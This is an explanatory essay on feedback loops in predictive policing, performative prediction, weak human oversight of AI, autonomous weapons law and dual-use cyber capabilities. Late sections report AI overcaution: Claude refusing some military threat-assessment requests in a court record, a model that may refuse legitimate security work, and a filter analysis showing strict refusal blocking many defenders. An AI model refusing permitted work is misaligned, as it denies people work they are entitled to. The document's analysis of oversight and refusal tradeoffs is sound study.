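Crimes get into police records when residents report them or when officers come across them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these reported and discovered incidents. Discovered incidents depend on where officers go. If a force sends more officers to the district with the most records, they will discover offences there that would have gone unnoticed without patrols. Those offences enter the database, the system's crime forecast for the district rises, and the force sends the officers back. This can happen even if officers record every offence honestly.

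PredPol, an American product whose maker later renamed it Geolitica, used a model borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its area, and the effect fades like a series of aftershocks:

predicted rate = m + the sum over past incidents of k × w × e^(−w × age).

Here m is the area's background rate, k is the average number of further crimes that follow from one incident, and w is the rate at which the effect fades. If w is 0.1 per day, the effect halves about every seven days. The formula uses no information about race or income, but it has no term for how many officers were in the area to record crimes.

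### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues built a model of the loop simple enough to analyse exactly. In it, one officer covers districts A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of that colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but past policing has left six records for A and four for B. To keep the example short, suppose also that she discovers one crime on every patrol. One possible week starts like this:

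| Day | Chance of patrolling A | District patrolled | Records for A afterwards | Records for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 67% | B | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 62% | A | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 64% | A | 10 | 5 |

After five days, A has twice as many records as B, although the districts have the same amount of crime. Other draws could have favoured B. Ensign and colleagues used an existing theorem about urns to show that the long-run share of patrols in A is a random number whose distribution depends only on the starting records. When A starts with six records and B with four, that share averages 60% and has only about a one in five chance of settling within five percentage points of the correct 50%. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct the error.

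The result is more extreme if crime rates differ. Suppose patrols discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, B would get 52% of them. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share instead tends to 100%, with probability 1.

This result concerns the very long run. If each district starts with 100 records and we ignore random variation, B needs about 3 trillion records before it gets 90% of the patrols. Real systems can drift much faster because they discard old data. If each new batch of records replaced the previous one, B would reach 90% after about 23 batches.

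### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a computer-generated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where residents were largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

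Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. To simulate the loop, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city.

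The 20% is assumed rather than measured. The survey estimates also place drug users at home, which may not be where they commit drug offences. Lum replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors. She adds that the simulated loop would appear even if the estimates were wrong.

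PredPol's stronger objection was that it did not forecast drug crime at all. The company told Mic (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh, similarly says that feedback is a danger with victimless offences such as drug possession, but that reports of crimes with victims depend less on whether police are nearby.

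The urn model supports this objection up to a point. Ensign and colleagues modeled two Oakland districts where estimated drug use would justify sending 57% of patrols to the busier one. When the model used only incidents discovered by patrols, the busier district eventually got every patrol. If reported incidents carry equal weight and accurately reflect crime, their formula gives the busier district about 60%. Better data can remove most of the error in this model. But in their simulations of PredPol, the algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

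### Performative prediction

Police patrols are one case of a more general problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that best fits a fixed distribution of data, but when predictions are performative, the distribution depends on which model is used.

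Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data once people act on its predictions, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk, which measures prediction error rather than harm, as

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

An optimal point, θ_PO, is a setting that makes PR(θ) as small as possible. A stable point, θ_PS, is a setting that retraining leaves unchanged:

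θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, but a different model might lead to data that are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 6% of customers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true default rate. The bank predicts 6%, charges accordingly, and 9% default. It retrains the model to predict 9%, and 10.5% default. Further retraining moves the prediction toward 12%, where it matches the actual default rate.

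At that stable point, the bank predicts the default rate exactly, but its own interest rates cause half the defaults. If the bank instead predicted 0% and charged the lowest rate, only 6% of customers would default. The average squared error would be 0.06 instead of about 0.106, which makes 0% the optimal point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

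ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in θ. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or settings change. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the model's best setting. In the bank example, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so the condition holds, and each round of retraining halves the distance to 12%.

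The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app could predict a jam, and drivers would avoid the road. The retrained app would then predict a clear road, and the drivers would return and cause a jam. Even when the conditions hold, retraining usually only approaches the stable point, so developers stop once the updates become small, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

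Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal points are close together when performative effects are weak enough. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case where retraining converges to the worst model available. Their example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Similarly, once every patrol in the urn model goes to B, every newly discovered crime comes from B, and no new record can show that A has nearly as much crime.

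Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to different models and then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk. This is an internal redesign, but to get the estimates, a bank might have to vary its interest rates and see who defaults. A model with low error can also be harmful, since a lender that drives nearly all its poorest customers into default can predict their defaults accurately.

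### What Ensign's correction repairs

Ensign and colleagues found a way to correct the patrol feedback loop without changing the forecasting software. Before adding discovered incidents to the data, the force randomly drops some of them. The probability of dropping an incident equals the share of patrols its district receives.

Suppose a police force sends 900 patrols to district A and 100 to district B, and officers discover a crime on one patrol in five. They record 180 crimes in A and 20 in B, although crime is equally common in both. To correct for the uneven patrols, the force drops 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 18 for each district. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol over a year, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the true ratio. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around it.

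The loop is therefore not a built-in risk if the force has the right data. The force needs to know which incidents officers discovered, because dropping residents' reports in the same way would introduce a new error. It also needs to know how likely each district was to get a patrol, and every district must get some patrols, since no adjustment can recover crimes that nobody was there to discover. Patrol data can be hard for outsiders to get. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), only 2 of 38 American police departments gave the newsroom data on when officers had patrolled the places PredPol picked out.

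The correction does not deal with unequal reporting. If two districts each have 100 burglaries and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the forecast will still give the first district twice the risk. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Akpinar and colleagues, who used synthetic crime data for Bogotá. Both forecasting models they tried predicted fewer hot spots in districts where residents reported less crime, whatever the actual crime rate. Ensign and colleagues accept that their correction may not work when reporting is unequal.

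Unequal reporting does not always make poor areas look safer than they are. The Markup cites a 2012 US government report that found Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and better-off victims. A developer could adjust for such differences with a good local survey of victims, but Lum and Isaac wrote in 2016 that no representative local sample of crime existed. The claim that redesign cannot fix unequal reporting therefore depends on this lack of data, and better surveys could overturn it.

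The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crimes with victims, residents of a heavily patrolled district will have fewer crimes to report, which counteracts the feedback loop.

Going back to simpler methods might not help. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with traditional hot-spot policing, in which analysts use simple statistics to find places with a lot of recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive methods were more accurate and less biased on average over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the simulated forces over-policed white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

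### Results in the field

The Markup checked 23,631 of Geolitica's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 against crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 were correct, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries, even though a forecast counted as correct if the crime happened at any time during a shift of more than 11 hours.

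The low hit rate partly reflects how rare crime is in any one place. The software made about 80 forecasts a day in a town that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day during that period. If each crime could match only one forecast, at most 28% of the forecasts could have been right even on the busiest day. With so few hits, a single forecast was a poor reason to send a patrol, but the hit rate alone doesn't establish whether Geolitica did better or worse than picking places at random or asking experienced officers.

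We cannot learn much about feedback loops from Plainfield either, because officials said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. The department paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, hardly used the software, and then dropped it. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Another company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

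Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) tested PredPol's approach in Los Angeles by having the software choose the hot spots on some days and human analysts choose them on others. The Markup (2021) reports that they found arrest rates for people of colour were about the same either way. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have relied on the same skewed records. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where police patrols would concentrate after years of use. The evidence for runaway loops therefore comes mainly from mathematics and simulations.

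### The debate in Britain and the United States

Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* describes a £4 million British government project to build, by 2030, an interactive map that forecasts theft, antisocial behaviour, knife crime and violence across England and Wales. Prototypes are due by April 2026. Sir Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, also wants to use prediction to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. He argues that such men often move from one victim to another and that cases against them are hard to bring to court. Forecasts about individuals raise further legal problems, and some jurisdictions restrict them.

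In June 2026 the government launched a national centre for police AI with £75 million over three years. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* lists the centre's first-year priorities as sorting digital evidence, dealing with deepfakes and tracing stolen goods. These tools help officers investigate crimes they already know about, so they carry less risk of a patrol loop than the map.

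American supporters of predictive policing present it as an extension of hot-spot policing. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 article from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that crime clusters in a few places and that forecasts can help forces use scarce officers well. It also says police should confirm that the tools work and adopt safeguards. Strong evidence supports hot-spot policing, but a force that buys forecasting software still needs to show that the software improves on an ordinary crime map.

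According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, 404 Media reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If those units learn from the searches that follow, they will have results only for the drivers they chose to have stopped.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told The Markup that "the problem with predictive policing is the policing part". He thinks cities should study where crime occurs but need not respond by sending officers. Analysts in Newark, New Jersey, found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the findings to choose which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Using a forecast this way changes the system's purpose and avoids the patrol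 loop, because a new street light does not add arrests to the next year's data.

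## When people cannot give the supervision a design relies on

Many AI systems make too many mistakes to act alone, so their designers count on a person to catch the errors. British police officers compare two faces by eye before they stop anyone, and Amsterdam planned for an employee to check every flag from Smart Check. Let m be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong and c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects. The share of decisions that stay wrong is then

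m × (1 − c).

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the supervisor corrects 80% of its errors, 2% of decisions stay wrong. If she corrects only 10% of its errors, 9% stay wrong. (These figures exclude correct outputs that she wrongly overrules.) The vendor determines the software's error rate and designs the screen she uses, which can affect the share of errors she corrects. But her employer decides how many cases she gets, how long she has for each, and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software.

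*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three supervisory roles. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews the overall results.

### How many alerts one person can check

Suppose a bank's fraud software sends one reviewer 40 alerts an hour. A proper check takes six minutes, because she has to read the account history and phone the customer. The alerts need 240 minutes of work every hour, but she has only 45 after breaks and paperwork.

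Share checked = (reviewers × usable minutes per hour) / (alerts per hour × minutes per alert), up to a maximum of 100%.

She can check 45/240 of the alerts, or about 19%. If four of the 40 alerts are wrong and she spots 80% of the errors in the alerts she checks, she catches 0.6 errors an hour on average, so c is 15%. She could instead give every alert about a minute. The bank's records would then show that a person had reviewed all 40, although she had not properly checked any of them.

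| Arrangement | Share of alerts properly checked |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, six minutes per alert | 19% |
| One reviewer with a better screen, three minutes per alert | 38% |
| Six reviewers, six minutes per alert | 100% |
| Six reviewers, six minutes per alert, decision due within two minutes | 0% |

Hiring more people helps when there are too many alerts to check, but not when each alert must be checked faster than one person can manage. Six people can check six alerts at once, but each check still takes six minutes unless they can divide it between them.

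Employers often buy such software to reduce staff, which makes the volume problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller team was responsible for about 100 times as many.

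### Experiments on automation bias

A supervisor with enough time may still rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called automation bias. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

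Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so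 the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings on whether time pressure has a similar effect as inconsistent, perhaps because the effect depends on the task.

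Some experiments probably exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, such as people paid to guess whether a stranger would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists and doctors above were experts doing familiar work, so expertise does not always prevent the bias.

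Kahn and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for military use. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% and 18% for trials where the AI was wrong.

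The cadets and the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets resisted bad advice better, possibly because of their military training, but the experiment cannot establish the cause. The public had taken part three years earlier, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, though the statistical analysis adjusted for that difference in skill.

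Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A better model can therefore weaken the supervision around it. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 4% of cases. An upgrade lowers the error rate to 2%, but she now trusts the system and catches only 10% of the errors, which leaves 1.8%. The upgrade is still worth having, but a vendor who assumed she would keep catching 60% would have predicted 0.8%, less than half the true figure.

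### Overruling the machine at work

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a review of incidents from a public database, describes a case from Britain. Immigrants had to pass an English test, and the testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for others. Two employees had to agree before a result counted as invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Reviewers classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable, clearing none. The government cancelled visas on this basis and began deportations. Whatever the true rate of cheating, software that flags almost everyone does little to distinguish cheats from honest candidates.

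Supervisors may also have good reasons to follow a score they doubt. NarxCare, an American tool, gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform their decisions. But many states require them to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the scores, and that some patients in severe pain have trouble getting medicine. Doctors who ignore a high score risk their careers, while following a wrong one mostly harms the patient. A more accurate score would help some of these patients, but the vendor can't change the penalties doctors face.

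People can also lose skill. Someone who rarely does a task gets less practice at the judgments needed to catch the machine's errors, and the cases still handled manually may be the hardest. Even a skilled driver of a partly automated car may have no time to act. Hoffmann cites US government investigations of crashes in which the autopilot handed back control less than one second before impact.

Officials do sometimes depart from a tool's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's (2018) finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Agencies seldom publish how often officials overrule a score, and the rate alone is hard to interpret. If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and officials overrule it in 20%, they may be catching every error or overruling only correct scores. An agency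 would need to know which cases they overruled and what happened afterwards.

### Laws that require a human

Many governments nevertheless treat human oversight as a main safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies.

| What the policy does | Number of policies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can add an official who approves everything |
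| Stresses that officials keep discretion to overrule | 14 | Officials may overrule correct outputs and accept wrong ones |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | People may lack the time or ability to give it |

Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies can make matters worse, because agencies adopt faulty tools in the belief that a human will catch the errors, and vendors can blame that human afterwards. He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. The experiments support his demand for evidence, but they give weaker support to a general claim that oversight fails, since the cadets resisted most of the bad advice they received.

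### What the law of war asks of an attacker

Autonomous weapons are the most demanding case. Once someone has launched or activated one, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The law of war, much of it set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to make three judgments.

| Rule | What it requires | What the answer depends on |
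|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects, and spare civilians and anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight | What people are doing at that moment |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Who is nearby, and what the commander is trying to achieve |
| Precaution | Take feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes unlawful | New information until the moment of impact |

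Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an ammunition truck in an empty field. By the time the drone arrives, the truck is outside a clinic. A perfect image classifier would still identify the truck, but an attack could now kill dozens of patients. If the enemy unit has meanwhile agreed to surrender, destroying the truck may bring no military advantage. The drone's camera cannot detect this loss of military advantage, which depends on events elsewhere and on the commander's plans.

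Engineers can deal with part of the problem by programming the drone to avoid known clinics. But its map won't show a family that took shelter in a barn this morning. Someone has to notice the family, reconsider the attack and get new instructions to the drone in time.

### How speed and lost communications remove the supervisor

A missile that travels at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away reaches a ship in 50 seconds, which is too little time for a crew to complete a six-minute check. Automatic defence may still carry little risk to civilians on the open sea with no civilian traffic, because almost anything approaching at that speed is a missile. Using the same defence near an airport or a shipping lane requires much more judgment.

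Jamming can also cut off the supervisor. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its radio link three kilometres from its target, a truck. In the 100 seconds before the drone arrives, a bus could stop beside the truck, and the supervisor could not call off the strike. The designer can keep a human in control by making the drone turn back whenever it loses the link. But an enemy can then defeat every such drone with a jammer, so an army that wants to strike under jamming will ask for one that continues to the target. Rivalry between armies adds to this demand.

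The risk is therefore built into a system whose purpose is to operate without communications and hit targets among civilians. It is smaller for a system meant to shoot down missiles over empty sea, even if both use the same software.

### The Red Cross and its critics

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The restrictions the ICRC has proposed since 2021 include limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use where civilians are present. These limits apply to purpose and setting, which fits the view that better software alone is not enough. The ICRC also objects on principle to letting machines make life-and-death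 decisions, and higher accuracy would not answer that objection.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that better systems could save civilians. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they sometimes try to protect themselves by firing too soon. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The cadets' frequent rejection of correct advice is consistent with the concern that people may overrule a system when it is right.

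The argument is strongest for identification, where software can be more accurate than a frightened crew. But one disaster cannot show how often removing people would save lives, and a crew that paid more attention to its instruments would also have spared the airliner. The argument is weaker for proportionality, because a weapon can identify every object correctly and still lack the information to judge whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths it would cause. Public data comparing civilian deaths with and without human approval would help, but little exists.

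Kahn and colleagues attribute the way Israel used Lavender, a system that proposed targets in Gaza, to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Early accounts suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to review these targets, but Kahn and colleagues consider those accounts probably incorrect. If they are right, a more attentive operator would not have solved the problem, because commanders had already chosen how much error to allow.

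### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its 2021 review conference failed to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and reported that an American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

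At the next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. A group of experts will recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

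Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare a separate process that does not need everyone's consent. Governments agreed on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions that way. A treaty made this way could set a standard quickly, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.

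### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the limits on them come from the general law of war, national policy and, sometimes, a supplier's contract. The US defence department's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike.

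Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful uses, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. After the talks broke down, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in February 2026 of endangering national security. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

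Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous targeting and mass surveillance. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the company said current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. Better models could remove that objection, but not the objection to mass surveillance, which concerned privacy. The department raised a different reliability concern, arguing that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents.

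The department had used two laws, and the courts reached different results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system.

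On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation also covers other ways of disrupting or manipulating a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic disagreed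 with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

Both cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither settled whether a model can safely choose targets without human involvement or who should decide that.

### What interface design and staffing can repair

Some interface changes improve supervision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI judged six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light helps only if the other models don't share ChatGPT's errors.

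Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting parts of the image to explain the AI's answer gave no significant protection. Designers may do more good by making the AI's output easier to check, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

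Employers can hire enough reviewers, give them authority to overrule, and protect them from punishment when they do so for good reasons. They can also check the results as a whole. The flag rate for the English tests should have been enough to stop the programme, although no single recording would have revealed the fault. Employers can measure c directly by adding known errors to the normal flow of cases, as the experimenters did, and counting how many the staff catch. If the staff catch 15%, the employer can't rely on a safety claim that assumes 80%.

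These measures work when a person can finish checking a decision before it takes effect. Carmakers can warn drivers earlier, but only if the software detects trouble earlier. A drone's operator can approve the target and set a time limit before launch, which leaves less time for the situation to change. Once the link fails, however, the operator cannot learn about the bus beside the truck or stop the drone, even with a better screen or a larger staff.

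## When the same capability serves protection and attack

A company that offers an AI model to the public often cannot tell from the text of a request what the user will do with the answer, much as a drone operator may lack the facts that decide whether a strike is lawful. This matters most for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Software security is the clearest example and provides most of the evidence from 2026.

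### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner never allowed. Suppose a hospital's booking program reserves memory for a name of 100 characters but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory and may crash the program or, in the worst case, let a stranger run his own code on the hospital's computer. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of such a flaw. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that an attack needs both a flaw and an exploit, and a model may be much better at finding flaws than at building exploits.

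The hospital's own security team does the same work. It searches the code for missing checks and often builds an exploit too, because a working one proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is. The team then writes a patch, a corrected piece of code, whereas a criminal would use the exploit to steal patient records. The two differ in their intent and in whether the hospital has authorised the work. A request to find the memory errors in some code and show that one of them is serious need not mention either.

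Removing a coding model's hacking skill would also make it worse at coding, its main purpose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview to strong coding and reasoning. A model that could not notice a missing length check would probably also write programs without one. Some risk of misuse is therefore built into any coding model that is open to everybody.

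### Why a stricter filter blocks defenders too

Developers can add a filter that gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those that reach a threshold the company chooses. In an invented example, a model receives 10,000 security requests in a week, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers.

| Filter | Attackers' requests blocked | Defenders' requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that came from attackers |
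|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 13% |
| Medium | 60 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 6% |
| Strict | 90 of 100 | 3,960 of 9,900 | 2% |

The strict filter blocks three times as many attackers' requests as the loose one, but 20 times as many defenders' requests. A better filter could improve every row, but only if attackers and defenders send different requests. If 100 users send the same words and one of them is an attacker, the filter must treat all 100 alike, just as a dropout model gives the same prediction to pupils with identical records.

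The company can do better by finding out who is asking. Suppose it checks the identity and employer of security professionals, and approves defenders who send 6,000 requests but also mistakenly approves attackers who send 2. If it exempts everyone it has approved from the strict filter, the filter blocks 1,560 of the defenders' requests instead of 3,960, and 88 of the attackers' instead of 90. Vetting changes who the users are, which is part of the system's purpose, so it does not count as internal redesign.

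### How developers restricted access in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

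In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards and planned a vetting programme for the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was deliberately conservative at launch, so Fable 5 might also refuse some legitimate security work. Since 6 October, vetted users have been able to apply for the three levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

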